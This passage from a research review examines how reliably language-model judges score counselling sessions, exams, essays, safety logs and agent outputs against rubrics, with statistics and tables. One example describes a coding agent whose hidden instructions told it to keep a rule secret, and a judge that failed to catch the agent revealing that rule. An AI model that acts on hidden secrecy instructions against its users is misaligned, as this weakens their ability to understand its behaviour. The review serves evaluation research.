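| The client's own counsellor | 1.36 | 1.61 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o | 2.03 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| CARE | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Giving every session the average rating | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.86 |

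Both models tracked the clients' ratings better than the counsellors did. The comparison is a little unfair to the counsellors, who completed their own version of the questionnaire and weren't trying to guess the clients' answers.

The last row, calculated from the spread of the clients' ratings, shows the error from guessing the clients' average score for every session. GPT-4o's errors were larger than this, while CARE's were about 4% smaller on goals and 19% smaller on the bond. A model like CARE can help sort many sessions from worse to better, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular client rated a session 2 or 4.

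Some mistakes came from giving more weight to words than to behaviour. One client arrived late and left early, but CARE inferred strong respect for the counsellor from the client's polite language. CARE's explanations need more caution than its scores. GPT-4o drafted the 9,516 explanations in the training data after seeing the clients' ratings, and counselling experts revised them. The clients never gave their reasons, so an explanation can cite a real exchange without identifying why the client was unhappy.

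Clients' reports are the most direct evidence available about how they felt, although people may answer politely or misremember. These reports are about human counsellors, and people may react differently to the same words from a machine.

### Asking experts

Experts are easier to recruit than people who match a persona, and they have established scales. *TherapyGym* (2026) tests a judge on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which scores 11 skills from 0 to 6. When the judge had a rubric and examples of each skill, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with those of human raters. *TherapyGym* compares this with the reliability of 0.59 that a 1986 study of the scale found among human raters. The two numbers are different statistics from different sessions, so their closeness doesn't show that the judge is nearly as good as a therapist.

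Written criteria seem to help. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, describes a study of 859 real counselling sessions in which detailed scoring guidelines raised the models' average correlation with experts by 23.61%. The best combination of model and prompt reached a correlation of about 0.50. On the subtle question of whether client and counsellor liked each other, the guidelines raised GPT-4's correlation by 76%.

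Researchers can also check whether a judge separates good sessions from bad ones. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) applies this check to motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. When clients argued against changing, therapists averaged 1.56 for attunement to the client in high-quality sessions and 0.49 in low-quality ones. Therapists in the low-quality sessions scored slightly higher on persistence towards the goal, averaging 1.95 compared with 1.66. Adding the two scores together would therefore reduce the gap between good and bad sessions from 1.07, the gap on attunement alone, to 0.78.

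A judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with one another and still have a serious fault. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) compares an early judge with clinicians on conversations about suicide risk. The judge matched individual clinicians on 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on the question, while clinicians matched one another on 36% to 48%. But the judge never rated the chatbot's behaviour "Actively Damaging", whereas clinicians did so in 7% of ratings.

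Experts can disagree without any of them making a mistake. The three clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbot safety for adolescents, reached only moderate agreement, partly because they disagreed about when a criterion applied.

Experts also have to infer the client's state. *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis* (2026) cites evidence that therapists tend to underestimate how good the relationship feels to patients. In Eberhardt and colleagues' data, therapists' and patients' ratings of the relationship correlated at 0.42, not much higher than the model's 0.38. A judge that matched therapists perfectly would therefore repeat their errors. The same limit applies to *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026). Its model ratings of empathy, rapport and self-disclosure agreed well with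 those of trained lay annotators (0.60 to 0.81), but the annotators were also outside observers.

It is hard to check a judgement even about what a speaker meant. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all of them, and trained people rated a sample of 60. The judge's scores for the five models broadly followed the human ratings but often differed a lot in magnitude, and the judge did worst on nuanced or non-literal remarks. Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to screen out weak models, not to replace people.

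That is a sensible use, although the sample had only 12 interpretations from each model. The judge and the human raters also used different criteria, so they could have disagreed without either being wrong. Both worked from the transcript, and the teachers might have corrected either.

### Waiting to see what happens

A later outcome can test a score without anyone rating the conversation again. Patients whom Eberhardt and colleagues' model rated as more engaged reported fewer symptoms at session 25, about 11 sessions after the average transcript. The correlation was −0.30. The link remained in patients whose data hadn't been used to choose the eight questions, though the confidence interval came close to zero. This doesn't show that engagement reduced symptoms, since patients who were less ill from the start may have found it easier to take part.

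Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, compared rubric scores with sales. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, in which consultants talked to parents looking for a partner for an adult child. It gave each conversation a score from 1 to 5 on each of seven dimensions. The parent went on to pay after 25 of the conversations but not after the other 35.

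| Dimension | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.368 |
| Pacing | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 0.178 |
| Product accuracy | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 |
| Remembering the conversation | 0.018 |
| Weighted total | 0.272 |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant after correction for testing seven dimensions. The total correlated less strongly with payment than either of them because it also counted dimensions barely related to payment. Raising the weight of pacing to 40% and dropping memory increased the total's correlation to 0.351. The team had chosen those weights from an earlier pilot, so this was partly an independent test.

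The pilot shows how a small sample can mislead. In its 14 conversations, those that did not lead to a sale scored higher on average than those that did, 2.70 against 2.48. But all three sales came from human consultants, whose conversations the team had drawn from completed transactions, and all ten AI conversations failed. Among the 60 conversations, all with human consultants, the successful ones scored higher, at 2.82 against 2.46.

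Memory could still be useful, because with 58 usable conversations, a correlation of 0.018 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.24 to 0.27. The same caution applies to empathy. Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that memory is irrelevant to payment and that the judge measured it properly, but bad measurement could also produce a correlation near zero. The judge also scored conversations after their outcomes were settled, so signs that a parent was about to pay could have raised the pacing scores.

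Payment is also a doubtful sign of a good conversation, because a consultant who frightens a lonely parent into paying would count as a success. Someone who returns to a chatbot for emotional support every night may be finding it helpful or may have become dependent on it. Even ordinary service outcomes can differ from the customer's view. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 33% of the conversations that passed τ-bench's database check to be failures or only partial successes.

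### Changing the input instead

After the pilot, Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on controlled changes, such as reversing a persona's needs or replacing a reply with a showy one. This is a fair way to test sensitivity because we can expect a reply suited to Lin to score lower for someone with different needs, even if we don't know Lin's true state. The reply stays the same when the needs change, so its style can't explain a drop in score.

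However, the card and the rubric determine the expected direction of the change, so EMPA's judge can correctly penalise a slogan under its rubric even if a particular person would have found it comforting. Zhang and colleagues accurately describe their experiments as validating EMPA's "internal properties". It is still unknown whether its scores track what people feel, which is the question behind the pilot.

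They think recruiting matching raters for every persona is rarely realistic, but a useful check wouldn't need that many. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking of the agents holds. For Lin's scenario, a team could recruit people preparing for a graduate entrance exam, randomly assign each person to one of two models, and ask afterwards whether they felt understood. If the people assigned to Seed 2.0 consistently felt more understood than those assigned to Claude 4.6 Opus, that would count against EMPA's ranking for people like Lin, however well its judge handles edited replies.

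## How consistently do language models grade against a rubric?

It takes much less time and money to check whether judges who apply the same rubric to the same answers give the same marks than to recruit people and ask them how a conversation felt. Recent models agree almost perfectly on exam questions with an official answer. On essays, two judges can differ by more than a fifth of the scale, and a judge's marks can shift when its developer releases a new version.

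### The intraclass correlation

The usual measure of this agreement is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = σ²(answers) / [σ²(answers) + σ²(judges) + σ²(rest)].

Each σ² is a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The second term measures how much the judges differ in overall strictness, and the third covers all other variation, such as one judge's dislike of one answer. The coefficient is 1 if all the judges give each answer the same mark, and near 0 if the mark depends mostly on who is grading.

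With n answers and k judges, researchers estimate it as

ICC(2,1) = (MS_R − MS_E) / [MS_R + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_C − MS_E)].

MS_R is k times the variance of the answers' average marks, MS_C is n times the variance of the judges' average marks, and MS_E measures the variation left over. Here is an invented case in which a lenient judge always gives one point more than a strict one:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | MS_R | MS_C | MS_E | ICC |
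|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three varied answers | 2, 5, 8 | 3, 6, 9 | 18 | 1.5 | 0 | 18 / 19 ≈ 0.95 |
| Three similar answers | 5, 5.5, 6 | 6, 6.5, 7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.33 |

An ordinary correlation would be 1 in both rows because the extra point doesn't affect it. The extra point does lower the intraclass correlation, but that correlation also falls from 0.95 to 0.33 when only the answers change and the judges disagree by exactly as much as before.

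### Grading national exams

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, used this coefficient to test whether cheap models can grade as reliably as expensive ones. The test used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwan's national exams, including proofs, translations and essays. A strong model had already extracted a rubric for each question from the published exam papers. In this study, "rubric" includes the official answer as well as any criteria and levels.

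GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote three sets of answers, one at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Lin added a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. Each of these six model configurations then graded all eight sheets three times, for a total of 24 × 8 × 6 × 3 = 3,456 gradings.

The judges gave the blank sheet zero every time and gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average. For the answers written by models, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in marks, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. Nearly all the rest came from particular judges marking particular answers unusually high or low. The intraclass correlation was 0.922, using one grading from each judge.

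Stronger judges didn't grade more consistently. The two cheapest judges had a coefficient of 0.913, while the two most expensive ones that Lin tried, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at high effort, had 0.813. Extra reasoning effort by a judge changed its average mark by at most 0.6 percentage points, although extra effort raised Luna's marks as a writer from 79.0% to 93.4%.

These figures probably make the judges look a little better than they are. The 95.6% appears to pool the answers to all 24 questions, so it would partly reflect differences in difficulty between questions. Six questions also had a single criterion with only two levels, which leaves little room for disagreement. No person marked any of the answers, so the study shows that the judges agreed with one another and recognised official answers, but not whether an examiner would have given the same marks.

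### The official answer did most of the work

Lin then took 12 of the questions and had the same judges grade the same answers with less guidance:

| Guidance for the judge | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference to reliability. Removing the official answer as well raised marks by an average of 7.4 percentage points and made the judges less consistent. They still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread in marks between writers shrank to about a third. Reasoning effort also began to matter, because a judge without the answer has to solve the problem before it can grade a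 solution.

Lin could remove the criteria and levels from a rubric without loss. This is a reason for caution on non-verifiable tasks, which have no official answer, because a rubric for emotional support consists of criteria and levels. The closest thing to an official answer in EMPA is the persona card, which states what the person needs but not what a good reply would be.

Lin's results don't show that criteria are useless when there is no official answer. Lin removed the criteria first and then both the criteria and the official answer, but never the official answer alone, which is the condition that matches a non-verifiable task. Three of the 12 questions were writing tasks for which the exam boards publish no answer. On these, the six writers' marks stayed within 4 percentage points of one another whatever guidance the judge had. Either the six essays were about equally good or the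 judges couldn't tell them apart, and it would take human markers to find out which.

### A low coefficient with ordinary disagreement

The original 24 questions fall into four groups of six, according to how much guidance the exam boards had published. In this table, disagreement is the average gap between the highest and lowest mark for the same answer, and spread is the standard deviation of the answers' average marks. Both are fractions of full marks:

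| Published guidance | Intraclass correlation | Disagreement | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or an official answer only | 0.466 | 0.080 | 0.043 |
| One criterion, two levels | 0.983 | 0.019 | 0.276 |
| One criterion, three or more levels | 0.953 | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| Two or more criteria | 0.944 | 0.085 | 0.233 |

The coefficient in the first row is low (0.466) because every answer received nearly the same mark, as with the three similar answers in the invented example. The judges disagreed slightly less there than in the last two rows, so the low coefficient doesn't show that judges disagree more without a rubric.

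Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how far this problem can go with statistics that need only one judge. One of them, KR-20, measures whether answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × [1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²].

K is the number of yes-or-no criteria, p_j is the share of answers that meet criterion j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The formula has no term for the judge, so it can't separate the judge's errors from the mix of answers being graded.

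Zhu constructed 210 short science answers by including some of ten possible claims and omitting the rest, so the correct verdict on every criterion was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them and produced usable output for 180. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the known correct verdicts. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore have scored about the same, so a KR-20 of 0.52 here is not evidence of a mediocre judge.

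In a simulation, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 still ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Errors can also raise KR-20 if they cluster in the same answers. Haiku's errors tended to do this, and scattering the same number at random would have lowered its KR-20 to about 0.47.

The other two statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, concern pass-or-fail decisions. Haiku's decisions were correct for 90% to 96% of answers, depending on the pass mark. A perfect judge scored only 0.54 to 0.68 on the dependability index, a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark. A perfect judge scored 0.75 to 0.85 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy, because this measure treats the ten criteria as a sample from a larger set and counts variation due to which criteria were sampled as error.

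The same doubt applies to the reliability of 0.95 that Eberhardt and colleagues obtained from eight questions about therapy sessions, because it also measures how well items agree with one another under one judge. Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on correct verdicts and reporting how varied the answers were. A hidden state has no correct verdicts to use, but a developer can still follow Zhu's other suggestion to reword the judge's instructions and measure how much the results change.

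### Strict and lenient essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* reports less favorable results on agreement than the exam study. This pre-registered audit fixed its hypotheses and decision rules before the main data collection. Twelve judges each scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 essays in English.

On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the judges' average scores ranged from 189 points below the human marks (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 points above them (Llama 3.3 70B). Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. A school choosing a judge by its correlation couldn't tell whether that judge was lenient or severe.

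The identity of the judge explained 16.7% of the variance in these scores, compared with 0.2% in the exam study. The essays had a five-part rubric but no official answer, which fits Lin's finding about what keeps judges in agreement. The comparison is imperfect because the audit used older models and limited their output to 100 tokens, which left them no room to reason before scoring. Longer responses might have reduced the differences between judges.

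Severity matters most when a decision depends on a fixed cutoff. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays in the collection passed on their human marks but failed on those of the judge Nova Lite. Adding a constant to its scores, estimated from 100 essays with human marks, cut that share to 10%, but another 16% then passed when their human marks were below 600. The correction removes a judge's general severity but not its disagreements about individual essays.

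Grading each essay several times doesn't solve this either. Nine of the 12 judges needed only one score per essay to reach a standard level of self-consistency, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from a trained marker's scores than a second trained marker was.

### When the judge changes version

The audit also compared older and newer models from the same family or company:

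| Change of judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family. If a school graded one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with 4.6, scores would drop by 133 points without any change in the writing. The models ran on a hosted service, so some of each shift may come from the service's software rather than the model.

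Agreement with human marks clearly changed in four of the audit's five comparisons between versions. This contradicted the audit's prediction that new versions would change severity but not agreement, which would have made the change hard to notice. Severity was still the more useful warning sign because it shows the size and direction of the shift. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays.

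A similar shift would distort scores more in EMPA, because errors build up over a conversation. The 133-point drop is about 13% of the essay scale, which would be about one point on each of EMPA's motivational ratings. Scores from two versions of a judge could be compared only if both versions had rated some of the same conversations.

### A halo result that reversed

The audit measured the halo effect, in which one overall impression of an essay influences all of its scores. It subtracted from each score the part predicted by the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity, then checked whether the remainders still rose and fell together, as a halo effect would cause them to.

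The judges seemed worse than trained human markers under the pre-registered comparison. Their remainders had an average correlation of 0.264, compared with 0.148 for the markers. This gap of 0.116 was only just over the required threshold of 0.10. However, the judges scored Portuguese essays on five competencies, while the markers scored English essays on different qualities.

After an independent reviewer raised this problem, the audit had the judges score the same English essays on the same qualities as the human markers, and analysed all the scores together:

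| | Judges, median | Human markers |
|---|---|---|
| First set of English essays | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set of English essays | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Most judges now showed less halo than the human markers, and none showed more than the worse of the two markers on either set. The markers' halo figures had also risen, from 0.00–0.26 in the first analysis to 0.36–0.59 in this one, although their scores hadn't changed. The measure evidently depends a good deal on which raters are analysed together, so the audit leaves open whether models have less halo than people.

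When six cheap judges scored each competency in a separate request, the median correlation between remainders fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This supports Rao and Callison-Burch's practice of sending criteria to the judge one at a time.

### More levels, less agreement

A finer scale can record smaller differences, but judges may not be able to use it reliably. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B label students' short science answers under schemes with two, three and five labels. The model matched the human label 76% of the time with two labels (correct and incorrect) and 57% of the time with five.

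Some decline is inevitable, because a lucky guess is less likely with five options. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34, so the extra labels made the task harder. The study is only indirect evidence about 1-to-5 ratings, because it tested a single older model and used five labels that don't form a scale, including "irrelevant" and "contradictory".

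Deng and colleagues also ran the judge ten times on each answer and kept a label only if a large enough majority of runs agreed on it. The strictest setting required all ten runs to agree. With five possible labels, 54% of the answers met that requirement, and their labels matched the human ones only 64.1% of the time.

A judge may use only a few of the score levels available to it. In a study of Thai law exams, Claude Haiku 4.5 could score answers from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, but all 15 of its scores on one set of answers were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written explanations were coherent legal analyses, so a developer who read only those might not notice that it was effectively grading pass or fail.

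Coarse criteria produce ties, as they did in JudgmentBench. Splitting the criteria, as CriterAlign does, may work better than adding scoring levels, but the judge can err on each additional verdict.

### One rubric, two readings

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), a Thai study, shows what happens when a rubric doesn't cover a case. Three qualified examiners and 26 language models graded 15 answers. They all had the question, the official answer and the bar's grading regulation, which bases the score on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 with good reasoning.

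In three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law that decides the case. The regulation doesn't say how serious that omission is:

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 1 |
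| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Examiner A treated the missing citation as fatal, while B and C took off a few points. All three accepted the conclusion. The three large models in the table each identified the missing section in their explanations but deducted different amounts for it.

Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 on these answers, close to B and C. Three averaged between A and the other two, and only GPT-5.4 Nano scored close to A, on two of the three answers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.77 for the three large models and 0.36 for the examiners. On the two questions without the disputed omission, it was 0.75 for both groups.

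The models agreed more than the examiners did because hardly any of them took A's view, which the regulation also permits, so the 0.77 doesn't show that they graded better. Choosing a judge for its agreement with the average examiner would further reduce the influence of A's view, because a judge that sided with A would score lower than one that sided with B and C. But three examiners are far too few to show which view most Thai examiners hold, and the comparison covers only 15 answers.

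The study also ran a variation of Lin's experiment. Removing the official answer lowered the three models' alpha from 0.77 to 0.47, and removing the regulation lowered it to 0.57. Written grading rules therefore helped here even when judges had the official answer, perhaps because the regulation's unusual scale is hard to guess.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous rubric terms from vague ones. An ambiguous term, such as "legitimate viewpoints" in OpenAI's rubric for political bias, has several meanings. A vague term has a clear meaning but a fuzzy boundary. Careful definitions can fix ambiguity, but the judge will still have to decide some borderline cases, however detailed the rubric is.

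Judges can disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion in a rubric for emotional support. Take the criterion "names the worry the person has expressed". Lin Xiaoyue fears that leaving her job was a mistake, and a model replies, "This exam is taking a lot out of you." One judge might accept that as naming the worry, while another might say it names only the strain. The rubric's author can add a rule that settles this, which would make the judges more consistent, but their grades still wouldn't show whether Lin Xiaoyue felt understood.

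### Rewording the rubric

A consistent judge should give the same verdict when a rubric says the same thing in different words. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this on judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether it broke a safety policy. They rewrote the policy by changing the grammar, substituting synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning stayed the same. They also repeated the original prompt, because a judge may change its verdict even when nothing else changes. For comparison, they tested what happened when they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one:

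| Judge | Verdicts that changed on repetition | Extra changes after equivalent rewrites | Extra changes after moving exceptions | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

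In Weng and colleagues' results, relaxing the policy changed many times more verdicts than rewording it did, almost all in the expected direction. These results don't support their claim that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". The cosmetic effects are still large enough to matter when two agents have similar safety scores.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, changed its verdict no more often when the policy was rewritten than when the test was repeated unchanged. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts involved clear cases and equivalent policies. Since rewriting caused no extra changes overall, many of those changes may be random.

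In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the descriptions the same but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then subtracted each score from 6 to convert it back to the original scale. If a judge follows the descriptions, its converted scores should match its original scores as often as scores from a repeated grading do. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement was lower after the reversal in 34 of 35 combinations.

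On one set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 gave the equivalent of their original score about equally often after the scale was reversed, in 80.8% and 81.9% of cases. But when the grading was repeated with nothing changed, Gemma gave the same score 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. The reversal therefore reduced Gemma's consistency by about 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by about 4. Few rubrics use 1 for the best answer, and people might also make mistakes on such a scale, so the test is better evidence that numbers influence judges than of how often ordinary rubrics go wrong.

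The rubric's wording can also change which judges look strict. In the essay audit, paraphrasing the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order of severity (a rank correlation of 0.89), but paraphrasing the English rubric changed the order more (0.56). A severity correction based on one English wording may therefore be wrong under another.

Chen and colleagues argue in their survey of rubrics that switching judges doesn't remove biases caused by a prompt's design, such as the order of the criteria or the labels on the scores. Newer results suggest that the size of these biases does depend on the judge. Reversing the scale on the news summaries lowered one judge's performance by 2.7 percentage points and another's by 24.9, and in Weng and colleagues' study the strongest model showed no sensitivity to rewording.

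Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each answer in both directions and averaging the results, which takes one extra grading and didn't reduce agreement with human ratings. A rubric's author could also have the judge choose a described level without seeing any numbers. A fixed key would then convert that level to points, as EMPA's does. Kim and colleagues didn't test this approach.

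## How often is a verdict on a single criterion right?

Scoring an answer in both directions makes a judge more consistent, but it can still be wrong. To measure correctness, researchers need human labels for whether each answer meets each criterion. In recent tests, language models matched such labels on roughly 70% to 97% of yes-or-no criteria.

### Physicians and chemistry teachers

OpenAI ran an early test of this kind for HealthBench in May 2025. Its grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. But OpenAI had refined the criteria to suit its grader, as Rao and Callison-Burch note, so another grader might do worse with them.

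In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested three newer but inexpensive judges on a sample of HealthBench. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the physicians' majority verdict 70.4% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.6%. Not every mismatch is a judge error, since physicians sometimes split on a criterion and the label records only the majority.

Results were similar in college chemistry, where teaching assistants had marked students' answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested Autorubric, their grading software, on these answers, Gemini 3 Flash matched the assistants on 78.0% of 819 verdicts. Adding five graded examples to the prompt raised this to 80.7%, correcting 54 wrong verdicts but making 32 right ones wrong. Other researchers had reached 86.8% with RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that they had trained on graded answers to the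 same questions.

### Research reports and coding agents

Student answers in that collection average about 120 words, so the judge can hardly miss the relevant sentence. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on much longer material. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each pairing a model's output with one yes-or-no criterion. Of these, 1,615 concern deep research, in which a model searches for sources and writes a report, and 843 concern coding agents. The reports average 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and the agents' logs average 49,400.

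In one example from the paper, a user asks a coding agent to print a secret key. The agent refuses and explains that a rule forbids it, but its hidden instructions had told it not to mention the rule. The criterion is whether the agent kept those instructions to itself. The judge passes the agent for protecting the key, although the right verdict is a fail.

Two groups of people labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4%, and Peng and colleagues rechecked the rest. They had already removed criteria that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to verify from the material, so the results show how judges perform on unusually clear-cut criteria.

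Of the coding criteria, 83% were satisfied, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 83% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Peng and colleagues used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of satisfied criteria that the judge passes + share of unsatisfied criteria that it fails).

The judge that always says "yes" scores 50% on this measure, as does one that guesses. The figures below average the measure over four categories of criteria in each domain:

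| Judge | Deep research | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges come close to the human average, even though the comparison favours the humans. It does so because the humans' verdict became the label wherever the two groups agreed. Newer models may do better. But small error rates add up over a rubric. A judge that is right 90% of the time on each of ten criteria gets all ten right only 35% of the time if its errors are independent.

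Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of mistake. Judges gave full credit for partial success. GPT-5.4, for example, credited an agent with combining repetitive tests because it overlooked the ones the agent hadn't combined. Judges also added requirements of their own. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described the right software filter because it hadn't called the filter a necessary safeguard. A judge's strictness also depended on the material. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding logs and lenient with research reports, so the same correction for strictness wouldn't work for both.

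### Stricter wording and repeated votes

On a fifth of the benchmark, Peng and colleagues told six judges to pass an output only if it met the criterion explicitly and completely. On coding logs, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. They conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording, although Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six. Some of these changes may be noise. If this subset has the usual share of unsatisfied coding criteria, it has only about 29 across four categories, so one changed verdict could move a score by about 2 points.

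They also had each judge vote several times on the same criterion. If a judge is right with probability p on each vote, the majority of three votes is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If a judge has probability p of being right on a criterion each time it votes, and its votes are independent, the majority of three votes is right with probability 0.90 when p = 0.8, but only 0.22 when p = 0.3. Voting therefore helps on criteria that a judge usually gets right and hurts on the others. Three votes raised scores on coding logs by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and more than five added little. GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one, because it was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria.

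### Wrong in the same places

A panel of different judges might outvote a mistake that one judge keeps making. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right 75% of the time.

Rao and Callison-Burch looked for judges that might make different mistakes by testing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation, whereas an ordinary language-model judge reasons before it answers. Both kinds of judge received the same 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, from seven benchmarks. The table shows how often they matched the human label in four sets:

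| Judge | Chemistry answers (yes or no) | Health conversations (yes or no) | Learners' essays (levels) | Assistant replies (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0% | 77.1% | 13.4% | 48.6% |
| Decider | 80.3% | 75.4% | 47.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% | 14.1% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% | 29.8% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% | 15.0% | 46.8% |

The decision models were competitive and cost much less. Jev judged all nine of the study's sets in 29 seconds for about 6 cents. Gemini cost about $20, and DeepSeek took an hour and 45 minutes.

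Accuracy was much lower on criteria with ordered levels, where only an exact match counts. On the assistant replies, always predicting the same level would have matched 60.0% of the labels, more than any judge in the table except the Decider. Human raters also often differed from one another. On the essays, a rater chose the rounded average of the other raters' levels 51.4% of the time.

The two kinds of judge made many of the same mistakes despite their different designs. On the errors Jev made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a cascade, in which the decision model keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. Even with the best possible confidence cutoff,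 the cascade gained at most 2.7 points over the strongest single judge.

Some of these shared errors may come from the labels. Nearly half of the essay labels fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. Most of the judges, however, scored essays lower than the raters had. Raters may also follow conventions that the written criteria leave out. Graded examples might help judges apply such a convention, but adding judges to a panel can't correct for one that none of them knows.

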